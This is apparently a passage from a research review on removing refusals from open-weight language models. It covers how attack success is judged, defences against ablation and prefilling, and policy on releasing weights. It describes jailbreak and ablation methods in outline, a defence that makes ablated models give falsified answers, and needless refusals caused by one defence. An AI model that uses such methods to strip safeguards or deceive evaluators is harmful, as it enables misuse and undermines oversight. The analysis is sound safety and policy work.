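Translation ranked first under the word list and last under the rubric. When the researchers read 50 of one model's final answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

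The rubric gives an answer a score of

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are grades from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. A success needs a score above 0.5. An answer with two grades of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while grades of 4 and 3 give 0.625 and pass. A small change in how generously the judge grades can therefore turn many failures into successes.

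The classifier was stricter than the rubric on fictional scenarios and far more lenient on translations, so no simple correction would convert one rate into the other. The procedures also differed in how they selected among multiple answers to the same request, which may explain some of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check their rubric judge against human labels.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) made a cleaner comparison because both of its judges scored the same stored answers. One was a guard classifier, a model that flags unsafe content, and the other judged whether the answer completed the harmful task. The guard inflated success rates by 41% to 68% on attacks using encoding and code. The two judges differed by at least five points in 17 comparisons, and the guard gave the higher figure in 16 of them.

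The two judges that Struppek and colleagues used were also guard models. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the reasoning model that seemed more resistant than the others, the best-strategy success rate was about a third when both judges had to agree, but 88% according to one judge alone and 97% according to the other. The highest rate may have come from a different strategy under each judge, which would widen the gap. Even so, the model would have looked about as vulnerable as the rest under either judge alone.

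Reported success rates can change with the judge, even within a single paper. In their main results, Kuo and colleagues report that abliteration succeeded on 26% of BeaverTails requests for their second defended model. In a later experiment with a different judge and a different selection of BeaverTails requests, the rate was 83%. On HarmBench, they report both 33% and 77% for that model under what they describe as the same search.

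### Checking judges against people

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) had two people label 200 answers from original and abliterated models as refusals or non-refusals, and the two agreed on 195. ChatGPT-5 was the best judge model, and its refusal counts for each model correlated with the human counts at about 0.98. A word list reached about 0.75. Some smaller judge models did worse, and one had a negative correlation.

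The word list tended to overcount refusals because it matched standard disclaimers in helpful answers. Small judge models often missed refusals that were indirect or mixed with partial help. However, the 200 answers came from only ten prompts, half of them harmless. Since the correlations compare totals, a judge could score well while mislabelling individual answers. The labels recorded only whether a model refused, so they can't be used to test whether a judge recognises harmful content.

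*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) used two human-labelled datasets to compare six published evaluation methods, including the HarmBench classifier that Kuo and colleagues used in their main tests. That classifier and two other methods agreed strongly with the human labels. The remaining three did less well, particularly on ambiguous answers that weren't refusals. Such answers are common after someone has bypassed a model's refusals.

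*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* suggests that judges that usually agree on ordinary models can disagree more often on edited ones. Young compared a word list with the judge model WildGuard on the same answers. The two methods disagreed on about 8% of answers from the original models and 28% of answers from the 42 ablated ones.

Some agreement happens by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

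κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the ablated models, the word list and WildGuard agreed on 71.7% of answers. The word list flagged 39.9% of answers as refusals and WildGuard flagged 31.5%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.399 × 0.315 + 0.601 × 0.685 ≈ 0.537. This gives κ ≈ 0.39, compared with 0.73 for the original models.

Average refusal rates can hide disagreement between judges. When the word list was applied to only the first 100 tokens of each answer, its refusal rate across the ablated models was within half a point of WildGuard's. For individual models, the two rates differed by an average of seven points, with the word list's rate higher for some models and lower for others. When the list was applied to whole answers, its refusal rate was 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's, mostly because of warnings and disclaimers later in the text.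 Young had no human labels, so these results don't show which judge was right.

### The same study, a different conclusion

Young mainly asked whether newer models keep more of their refusals after ablation than their predecessors do, and the answer sometimes depended on which requests he counted. For one pair of models and one family of edits, the newer model kept 4.7 points more refusals overall. It kept 49.3 points more on 200 requests for malicious code, but 6.8 points fewer on the other 772 requests. An evaluator using only one of these sets would have reached a confident conclusion that the other set contradicts.

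The results also depended on how much Young allowed an edit to change a model's first-token predictions on harmless requests. Young checked what would have happened under other limits, and in three of the four main pairs, a different limit changed which of two families of edits lost less of its effect on the newer model. This check is weaker evidence than the main results because it used word-list counts on the requests that had guided the search for edits.

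Some of the variation was due to chance. Young repeated ten of the searches with a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. With one method, a 14.2-point difference between an older and a newer model disappeared. A study that makes each edit only once can easily report a difference of that size where none exists.

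### Answers that don't refuse and don't help

A model can stop refusing without giving a harmful answer. It might repeat the question, change the subject, offer general remarks or reach its output limit before the useful part. In Young's main comparison, the HarmBench classifier judged only 75.1% of the ablated models' non-refusals to be harmful. At that rate, an ablated model that refused 10% of requests would give harmful answers to about 68% of them, even though its non-refusal rate would be 90%.

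Even a detailed answer might be wrong, and if it were fluent, it would score as well as a correct one on the rubric's grades for specific and convincing writing. Young cites a study in which removing one direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but barely improved its performance on a security task, where its score rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

Struppek and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, because doing so would have required experts in sensitive subjects. Compiling the correct answers would also have created a dangerous document. The researchers expect most of the answers to be largely correct because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. This inference is reasonable for simple factual requests, but less so when a prefill makes the model skip its reasoning. Skipping reasoning sharply lowered gpt-oss-120b's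 scores on MATH-500.

Accuracy also affects how useful a success in 115 attempts is. An attacker can easily discard refusals, but if several of the remaining answers contradict one another, only someone who already knows the subject can tell which one to trust. The any-success rate reflects the help an attacker gets only if the attacker can identify the good answer, so it probably overstates the help a novice would get with a difficult technical question.

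### What a comparable rate needs

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Comparing the best of many attempts with a single attempt fails the first condition, as would comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another. They wrote about prompt-based jailbreaks, but the same conditions make sense for ablation and prefilling.

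A study of either technique should therefore report:

- which requests it used, with separate results for each source or subject
- the exact model, system prompt, chat template and sampling settings
- how many answers, openings or edits it tried per request, and the success rate after one attempt as well as after all of them
- the rate without the technique, using the same number of attempts
- the results for each opening or edit, and how much they change when someone repeats the search, since *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a single figure is incomplete without the spread across variants
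- what the judge counts as a success, and how often it agrees with people on answers from the modified model
- how many answers were refusals, how many were empty or off the subject, and how many gave real help
- the modified model's accuracy on harmless questions of similar difficulty, if nobody can safely check the harmful answers

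## Can open-weight models be trained to resist both techniques?

Current evidence suggests that training can make open-weight models only partly resistant to both techniques. In published tests, extra training has cut the success rate of ablation or prefilling by half or much more, sometimes with little loss of ability. But researchers have rarely tested one model against ablation, prefilling and harmful fine-tuning together, and someone who has the weights can use whichever works best. Most of these defences also leave the model's knowledge in place.

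### Teaching a model to turn back

Prefilling succeeds when a model rarely switches to refusing once it has begun to comply. Qi and colleagues therefore wrote training examples of that switch. Each of their 256 "safety recovery examples" contains a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to give the refusal after the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k is zero, as in ordinary safety training, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.

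Training on refusals alone could make the model refuse everything, so the researchers mixed in harmless requests x′ with the model's own original answers y′. The training minimises the average of

α × [−ln P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) × [−ln P(y′ | x′)]

The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely after a harmful opening, and the second falls as the model stays closer to its usual helpful answers. With α set to 0.2, the helpfulness term has four times the weight of the recovery term.

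The table shows how often the model gave a harmful answer after an opening of each length.

| Tokens supplied | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After the extra training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The training made the model only slightly worse at following ordinary instructions, with its win rate against an older reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also helped against attacks it hadn't included, though less completely. The success rate of GCG, the automated search for adversarial suffixes, fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests.

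These results come from one seven-billion-parameter chat model, and the test openings were no longer than the training openings. Zhang and colleagues tested other models with 500-token openings, but this experiment doesn't show whether the retrained model would recover that late. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke the retrained model's safeguards, although the attack success rate was lower than before in several cases.

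Qi and colleagues proposed a separate remedy for harmful fine-tuning, a training loss that penalises large changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with the ordinary loss raised the rate of harmful answers to 88.9%. With the restricted loss, the rate was 4.6%. A company that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service could require this loss, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary one, so the remedy does not protect open-weight models.

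### Training with the refusal direction missing

The same idea can be applied to ablation by training the model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, had reason to expect this to help against prompt jailbreaks too. They compared three models' activations for harmful requests with and without four kinds of jailbreak, and found that the jailbreaks shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual level for harmful requests, the jailbreaks almost stopped working. Arditi and colleagues had seen the signal fall under one adversarial suffix but hadn't tried restoring it, so this result is considerably stronger evidence that prompt jailbreaks and ablation act on the same signal.

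ReFAT trains a model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers, plus 150 harmless requests that only sound risky. For some of the harmful requests, software removes the refusal direction from the model's activations while still training the model to refuse. The direction changes as the weights change, so the software recalculates it every four training steps. After training, the model runs without the direction being removed.

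Yu and colleagues then ablated the trained models. The figures are attack success rates averaged over three judge models.

| Model | No extra training | Same data, no simulated ablation | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Simulated ablation helped all three models much more than just seeing more refusals did. The middle column shows that more refusals helped one model a good deal and another hardly at all, so they can't alone explain the improvement.

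MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.7 points. On 100 harmless requests that sound risky, the Mistral model's compliance rate fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, while the other two models' rates changed by no more than half a point. The method needs only about 50% more forward passes (runs of the model on a piece of text) than ordinary fine-tuning, whereas a rival defence that searches for new attack prompts during training needs more than 2,500 times as many.

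Yu and colleagues didn't test prefilling, but their training might help against it. In their sample answers, the ablated Llama model still tended to open in a friendly, agreeable tone and then declined. This closely resembles the recovery that Qi and colleagues taught directly, but a few sample answers aren't enough to tell how often it happens.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, train against both techniques at once. Their method, DeepRefusal, gives the model a harmful request and the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and teaches it to refuse from there. Meanwhile, it removes the refusal direction at random places:

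h′ = h − Q × M × r̂(r̂ᵀh)

Here h is the activation at one layer and token. Q is randomly 0 or 1 for each layer, and M is randomly 0 or 1 for each token within a layer. Training removes the direction only where both are 1. If each were 1 half the time, the model would lose the direction at about a quarter of all positions, and at different ones in every training step. The model therefore can't learn to depend on a layer that training always leaves intact.

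DeepRefusal lowered attack success rates by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, and the paper describes the loss of capability as minimal. The reduction is relative, so a success rate of 80% would fall to 4%.

Unlike Yu and colleagues, Xie and colleagues calculated the refusal direction only once, before training, because recalculated directions were unstable, and they found that a fixed direction worked well enough. But if training moves the refusal signal elsewhere, the simulated ablation keeps removing the old direction, and the later stages of training use a weaker attack than a real one. Any test of such a model should therefore use a direction calculated from the trained model. Xie and colleagues also didn't test fine-tuning attacks. That is reasonable for a paper about ablation and prefilling, but it leaves a large gap in the evidence on how far to trust the defence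 in a downloadable model.

### Spreading or hiding the signal

Stock refusals are short and all look alike. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) therefore uses extended-refusal fine-tuning, which trains models to give longer refusals that spread the refusal signal over many tokens. According to the review of defences in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, abliteration reduced refusals by at most 10% in the trained models, compared with 70% to 80% in undefended models. These figures count refusals, not harmful answers, so they don't show how useful the remaining answers were.

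Young collects mixed evidence on whether training like this spreads refusal out inside the model. In one study of a one-billion-parameter model, more varied refusal openings made the related activations vary along more directions, and removing a single direction then worked less well. In another study, adversarial safety training of a seven-billion-parameter model moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it in a few dimensions.

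Two defences from 2026 rely on deception. One plants decoy directions in the model so that calculating the difference in means gives a misleading result. This cut the success rate of one weight edit on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 88.7% to 18%. The other leaves the refusals removable but trains the model to answer most hazardous requests with false information once someone has removed them.

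Falsified answers might protect the public, but they would make evaluation harder. An ablated model that gives wrong answers to dangerous questions looks like one that can't answer them correctly. The usual check, asking the original and edited models the same harmless questions, wouldn't reveal the falsification if it were limited to hazardous material. Evaluators would need the developer to tell them about the defence.

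Young also warns that defences built around the calculation of a refusal direction may lose their value if attackers stop calculating one.

### Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to preserve refusals after someone modifies the weights, but their designers mostly considered fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested two of these safeguards against attacks that don't involve fine-tuning.

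TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated attacks. Each training step simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how likely the attacked copy still is to refuse rather than comply, and adjusts the original weights to make refusal after such an attack more likely. The method is meant to produce weights from which fine-tuning can't easily recover harmful behaviour.

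SEAM trains the model so that the gradient for harmful answers points away from the gradient for harmless ones. An attacker who makes the model better at harmful tasks should therefore make it worse at harmless ones.

Kuo and colleagues applied both safeguards to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives attack success rates on three sets of requests.

| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
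|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

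SEAM made the model look safer in ordinary use but gave it little protection from ablation. This is unsurprising, because SEAM is designed to make fine-tuning on harmful data damage the model, and ablation involves no fine-tuning.

TAR held up better, but its HarmBench results are odd because the protected model gave harmful answers to 29% of requests with no attack, four times the rate of the unprotected model. All the ablation figures come from tests that allowed 96 attempts per request. TAR's 26% on BeaverTails rose sharply with a different judge and a different selection of requests.

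The prefilling column offers little reassurance, because it comes from a single generic opening. In a small model from a different family, the same opening raised SEAM's rate from 1% to 34%, more than ablation did. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* describes the same kind of test in its abstract and concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment". But ablation doesn't measure how many tokens deep a safeguard goes, and the prefilling test was too weak to establish that. The results better support Kuo and colleagues' other conclusion, that the harmful knowledge is still in the models.

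Both safeguards made the model less capable. Its MMLU score was 68.0% without either, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Guessing would earn about 25%, so TAR removed nearly half of the model's score above chance. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore come from lost capability, because a judge looking for harmful content can score a muddled answer as harmless. Consistent with this, ablation lowered the TAR model's score for similarity to reference answers on ordinary instructions from 28.9 to 21.6, while the other two models' scores rose. Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR keeps harmful and harmless requests more clearly separated in the model's activations, which could also explain some of the resistance.

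### Adding ablation to the training

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which works like TAR but uses ablation as the simulated attack. ART makes an abliterated copy of the model, choosing the layer where the edit makes harmful answers most likely. It then calculates a change to the weights that would make those answers less likely in the copy, and applies that change to the original model.

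The table shows results for ART on a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, alone and on top of the other two safeguards. Each cell shows the rate before and after ART was added. The attacks used BeaverTails, and the last column used ordinary harmless instructions.

| Starting model | Ablation | Prefilling | Both | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 93% → 49% | 20% → 5% | 96% → 67% | 0% → 11% |
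| SEAM | 80% → 64% | 16% → 2% | 76% → 68% | 3% → 9% |
| TAR | 76% → 55% | 4% → 1% | 66% → 56% | 13.5% → 5% |

ART nearly halved the success rate of ablation on the model with no other safeguard. But that model, which had refused no harmless instructions before, now refused one in nine, and few developers would release a model that does that. With TAR, needless refusals went down, so ART doesn't always increase them. These were short training runs on a very small model, and the researchers present ART as a first attempt.

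On the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, with a different judge, ART cut the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but left the rate for fine-tuning at about 77%. With ART and TAR together, the best combination in the study, ablation still succeeded on 67% of requests and fine-tuning on 43%.

### Safety built into pretraining

The defences so far all retrain a finished model. A developer could instead build safety into pretraining, where most of the model's knowledge comes from, and hope that a late edit can't reach it. Agnihotri and colleagues tested this on checkpoints of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that the *Safety Pretraining* project had released. The checkpoints add safety measures one or two at a time:

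- unfiltered text
- only text that a classifier rated safe
- safe text, plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary material
- the same with tags that mark harmful content
- the same rewritten material with examples of refusals instead of tags
- everything combined

The researchers ablated each checkpoint and counted how many of 50 harmful requests it refused. The version that combined all the methods kept almost all its refusals. Adding either tags or refusals to the rewritten text also helped. Filtering did not protect refusals, either alone or combined with rewriting. The version with both filtering and rewriting had refused more harmful requests than any other before ablation, so a high refusal rate beforehand did not predict how many refusals would remain.

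The paper takes this as support for spreading safety signals through the model instead of relying on a narrow refusal style. It also concludes that refusal-only training is the most fragile, but none of the six checkpoints was trained on refusal examples without the other measures, so the comparison doesn't directly test that conclusion.

The edit itself is a bigger worry. As the paper describes it, the researchers centred the harmful and harmless activations separately, each on its own average, before searching for the direction of greatest variation. This removes the difference between the averages, which Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. The edit did reduce refusals in several models, so it removed something relevant. But a checkpoint that kept refusing may have done so because the edit missed its refusal direction. This could also explain why one of the standard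 models in the comparison lost no refusals.

The samples were also small. With 50 requests, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the paper gives no error bars. The results make combined safety pretraining worth testing at a larger scale and with stronger edits.

### Are newer models harder to ablate?

If developers had been solving this problem without publicizing it, newer models should resist ablation better than older ones. The developer of one ablation method has said that they do, at least against edits that remove a refusal direction. Young tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer models from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. In the four pairs with larger models, the newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

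He edited every model with several direction-based methods and with one optimised method, which adjusts the weights towards a goal without first calculating a refusal direction. He ran 100 automated trials of each method on each model. A judge model then counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited model still refused. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the newer model refused more.

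| Pair | Before any edit | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimised edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| C | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| D | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| E (small models) | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Pair C fits the claim. The two models refused about equally often before editing, the newer one refused far more often after direction-based edits, and the optimised edit erased the difference. Pair D shows nearly the reverse, since its newer model refused much more often before editing but had no advantage afterwards. In pair E, the newer model's lead after direction-based edits was about the same as its lead before them, so it doesn't seem to have resisted the edits any better than the older model.

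Much of the table could be noise. Young repeated the searches only for pair E, where the results for a single edited model varied with a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The difference between two such results has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2 ≈ 13 points, so a gap between two single runs needs to be about 26 points to stand out clearly. Averaging over several methods reduces the noise somewhat. Young modelled the noise in two ways, and only the 36.9-point difference in pair C stood out under both.

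However, someone else had already published an abliterated version of pair C's newer model that refused 0.7% of the requests, compared with 10.8% for the best version Young made, and lost almost no general ability. So the newer model was harder to ablate with a fixed method and budget, but it could still be ablated.

The comparison also cannot show that safety training caused the differences, because the models in each pair differ in size, architecture and training data too. Four of the ten models rescale each layer's output in a way that incidentally reduces the effect of some edits, and adjusting one method for this lowered refusals in all four. An evaluator could mistake this resistance for a deliberate safeguard.

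### When the knowledge is still there

A defence that protects refusals could deter people even if the model is still able to help with the requests it refuses. If bypassing refusals takes specialised training data and a good deal of computing power, many casual users won't bother.

An average success rate is a poor measure of how well a defence protects open weights, because once one person makes a working version without refusals, everyone else can download it. Suppose a defence leaves a skilled person only a 1% chance of making such a version, and 500 people try. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99%. The chances wouldn't really be independent, since a defence with no weakness would stop all 500, but no defence described here comes close to having no weakness.

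The argument for keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model altogether is that bypassing refusals can't bring out knowledge the model doesn't have. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) takes this approach by filtering the pretraining data. Ablation and prefilling are then the natural way to check whether the filtering worked, as long as someone also tests whether the answers are useful. Agnihotri and colleagues counted only refusals, so their result doesn't show whether the filtered checkpoint gave useful answers.

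Filtering has gaps that better classifiers won't close. A user can paste the missing information into the prompt or let the model search the web. Browsing helped gpt-oss, whose pretraining data OpenAI had filtered to remove hazardous biology. A user with more resources can train the model on the missing material. Dangerous knowledge also overlaps with ordinary science, so a developer who wants a good biology assistant may have to leave in pieces that a capable model could put together.

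Many harmful requests take no special knowledge to fulfill. A model that can write a polite email from a bank can also write a fraudulent one, and no filter can remove only the ability to write the fraudulent one. For such requests, refusal training is the only protection inside the weights, even if someone can easily remove it.

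## What do the results mean for decisions to release model weights?

A developer who publishes a model's weights should assume that someone will remove its refusals, because no training method tested so far reliably prevents this. The decision to release therefore depends mainly on what the model can do without refusals, and on how much that adds to what people can already get elsewhere.

### Release can't be undone

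A company that hosts a model can fix a mistake for all its users at once. After a developer publishes the weights, a safer version reaches only the people who choose to download it, and someone who wants dangerous help has good reason to keep the old copy. Publication also limits what the law can do. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints.

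A published model also has to withstand techniques invented after its release. Developers who released chat models in 2023 couldn't have tested them against the ablation method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, and the copies people downloaded haven't changed since.

A developer who holds the weights back can still release them later, which is a reason to wait when the risk is uncertain. But researchers and defenders can't use the model in the meantime. One compromise is to host the model first. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a service for 11 days before it published the weights, and the UK and US institutes released their assessment during that time. However, 11 days is short for a study that involves fine-tuning, and outsiders can't ablate a model they reach only through a hosted service.

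After a model's weights are released, altered copies circulate on the same public repositories as the original. The largest models need expensive hardware to run. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. However, some sellers host altered models, so their customers need only an account.

Someone can at least intervene at those services. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, wants companies that run models for others to check customers who use altered models at scale. Those checks wouldn't affect a copy on someone's own computer.

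### Did ablation change the risk?

Arditi and colleagues estimated in 2024 that their method could remove the refusals of a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They accepted that the method "marginally lowers the bar", but judged that it didn't substantially change the risk of publishing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals.

This argument is convincing about skilled attackers, who could have fine-tuned a model anyway. But ablation was easier than fine-tuning, and it probably did more to increase the number of people who use altered models than to expand what a determined person could do.

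The argument also doesn't show that publishing weights is safe, because it is about publishing a method. If anyone could already remove a model's refusals, then those refusals were never a good reason to consider its release safe. Arditi and colleagues themselves described existing safety techniques as insufficient to prevent misuse of open models. They considered the risk low partly because models at the time had limited abilities, and they expected that it could become significant in the near future.

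Open-weight models have since become much more capable. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, a hacking ability that worries a government when it first appears in a closed model could be available to download within a year. The estimate doesn't cover biology or chemistry, where the gap may be different.

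### The case for open weights

An organisation that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send confidential documents to another company. It can also keep using the model if the developer raises prices, changes the product or withdraws it. Governments and institutions that will never train a frontier model can run one under their own laws. Tech Against Terrorism accepts all these benefits, although it strongly criticises how developers release open models now.

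Safety research benefits too, and most of what anyone knows publicly about refusal directions comes from open models.

In July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, warning that these could undermine competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Some of the signatories have a commercial interest in avoiding restrictions, since Meta publishes open models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. But Hedlin also points out that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese, and wants the US to make developing safer ones a national priority.

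A new, more capable open model could still cause harm, even though American restrictions wouldn't remove the Chinese models already available. Making an open model safer would take more than better refusals, for example training data without the most dangerous material.

### Testing removal before release

Tech Against Terrorism proposes that any developer of a frontier open-weight model should try to remove the model's refusals before releasing it, and publish the results. If the refusals can be removed and the model is highly capable, the organization thinks it may be right to control the release or not release the model at all.

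The organisation says it knows of no published test of this kind for any major open-weight release. OpenAI came close when it trained the refusals out of gpt-oss for a worst-case study, but the study mainly measured what the model could do afterwards rather than how hard the refusals were to remove.

Measuring what a model can do without refusals is more useful for a release decision than measuring how well it resists their removal. On current evidence, someone with enough skill can remove the refusals from nearly any open-weight model, so a rule that required resistance would come close to a ban on capable open models. Models differ much more in what they can do without refusals, so measuring that is a better way to tell which releases are dangerous.

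Testing how well a model's refusals resist removal would still show whether removing them takes an afternoon or requires a specialist team, and publishing the results would give developers a reason to improve that resistance. But a good result would need an expiry date, because it covers only the techniques known when the developer ran the test.

### A pilot test of terrorist misuse

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism reported the results of a pilot that tested how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of the 27 were altered versions that third parties had stripped of their safety training. They worded each request three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be doing research.

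The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. If every model gave the same number of responses, the 25 unaltered models fully refused about 61% of the time:

(27 × 57% − 11% − 0%) / 25 ≈ 61%

Removing the safety training made a large difference, but the unaltered models already failed to refuse about two in five requests. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research, which requires no access to the weights, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. In 15% of responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it.

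Nor did the results divide neatly between open and closed models. One of the two safest was an open-weight model.

This small first run covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had listed, and each test was a single text message with no follow-up and no jailbreak. Two altered models with roughly 90 responses each can't represent the thousands in circulation. Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures lower bounds because a persistent user would get more answers. That is reasonable for how often models comply, but the figures for how much they help may be too high, because graders can overrate an answer. The 89% and 100% are compliance rates and don't measure whether the answers were accurate.

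### Is the information already public?

A common objection is that anyone could find the same information with a search engine. If so, a model without refusals adds little danger.

The pilot tested this objection. For each request, the testers ran automated web searches and collected what a competent person could find in a comparable time. They graded how much the model's response added. Around a third of responses gave real help beyond what the search had found. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond public sources, and nine produced material that the organisation judged accurate and usable.

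Comparing models with web searches is the right idea, because what matters is the harm a model adds. But "at least one answer" is a low bar when each model gave about 90 answers. An automated search is also an imperfect substitute for a person, since a novice might find less and someone with more time or expert contacts might find more. A trial in which people attempt a task with and without the model would provide better evidence, though it would need many more than the 20 participants in Reflection's trial.

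Tech Against Terrorism also argues that the objection wrongly assumes a model helps by supplying a single decisive piece of information. A model can gather scattered facts, correct misunderstandings and encourage someone over many conversations, and small amounts of help can add up. This is plausible, but a test of single messages can't show it. The organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. Those records don't show how many of the attacks would have failed without AI. Some terrorism researchers expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do.

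The objection is weakest when the model does the work itself. Plenty of information about hacking is public, but breaking into a network also takes labour and skill. An agent that carries out the steps supplies those too, as Kimi K3 partly did in the simulated attacks.

Altered versions of existing models are also an alternative to a new release. Suppose a novice could complete 30% of a dangerous task with web searches, 45% with the best altered model already available and 50% with an altered version of a new model. The new release would add 20 points over searching but only 5 for someone who already has the older model, so its developer could fairly say that the release changes little.

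But the next developer can make the same argument. If four releases in a row each add 5 points, the total rises by 20 points, even though each increase is small. Developers should therefore compare a new model with web searches as well as with the models already available.

### US rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

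The order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It doesn't mention open weights or testing models with their refusals removed.

The White House finalised the framework in August but hadn't released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the unknowns. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it applies only to closed-source models and that nothing in it restricts open models after release (*Scoop*, 2026). Officials also told companies that they were considering extending it to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

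Critics object to the exclusion for opposite reasons. Fortune (2026) noted that it seems to leave out the Chinese open-weight releases that worry US officials most. Some people in the industry fear that it will hurt open developers, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

The exclusion also limits the review to hosted models, which need it less because developers can still fix them after release. Even without the exclusion, though, a voluntary American framework couldn't have made Chinese developers submit their models.

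### EU rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume developers who follow the code meet the Act's requirements.

The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (European Commission) covers only models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb puts training at six calculations per parameter per token. By that rule, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes

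6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

calculations, or about 7% of the threshold. Most of the small models in ablation studies would therefore fall outside the chapter.

Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model above the threshold. The AI Act relieves open-source developers of some documentation duties, but the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* noted that this exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

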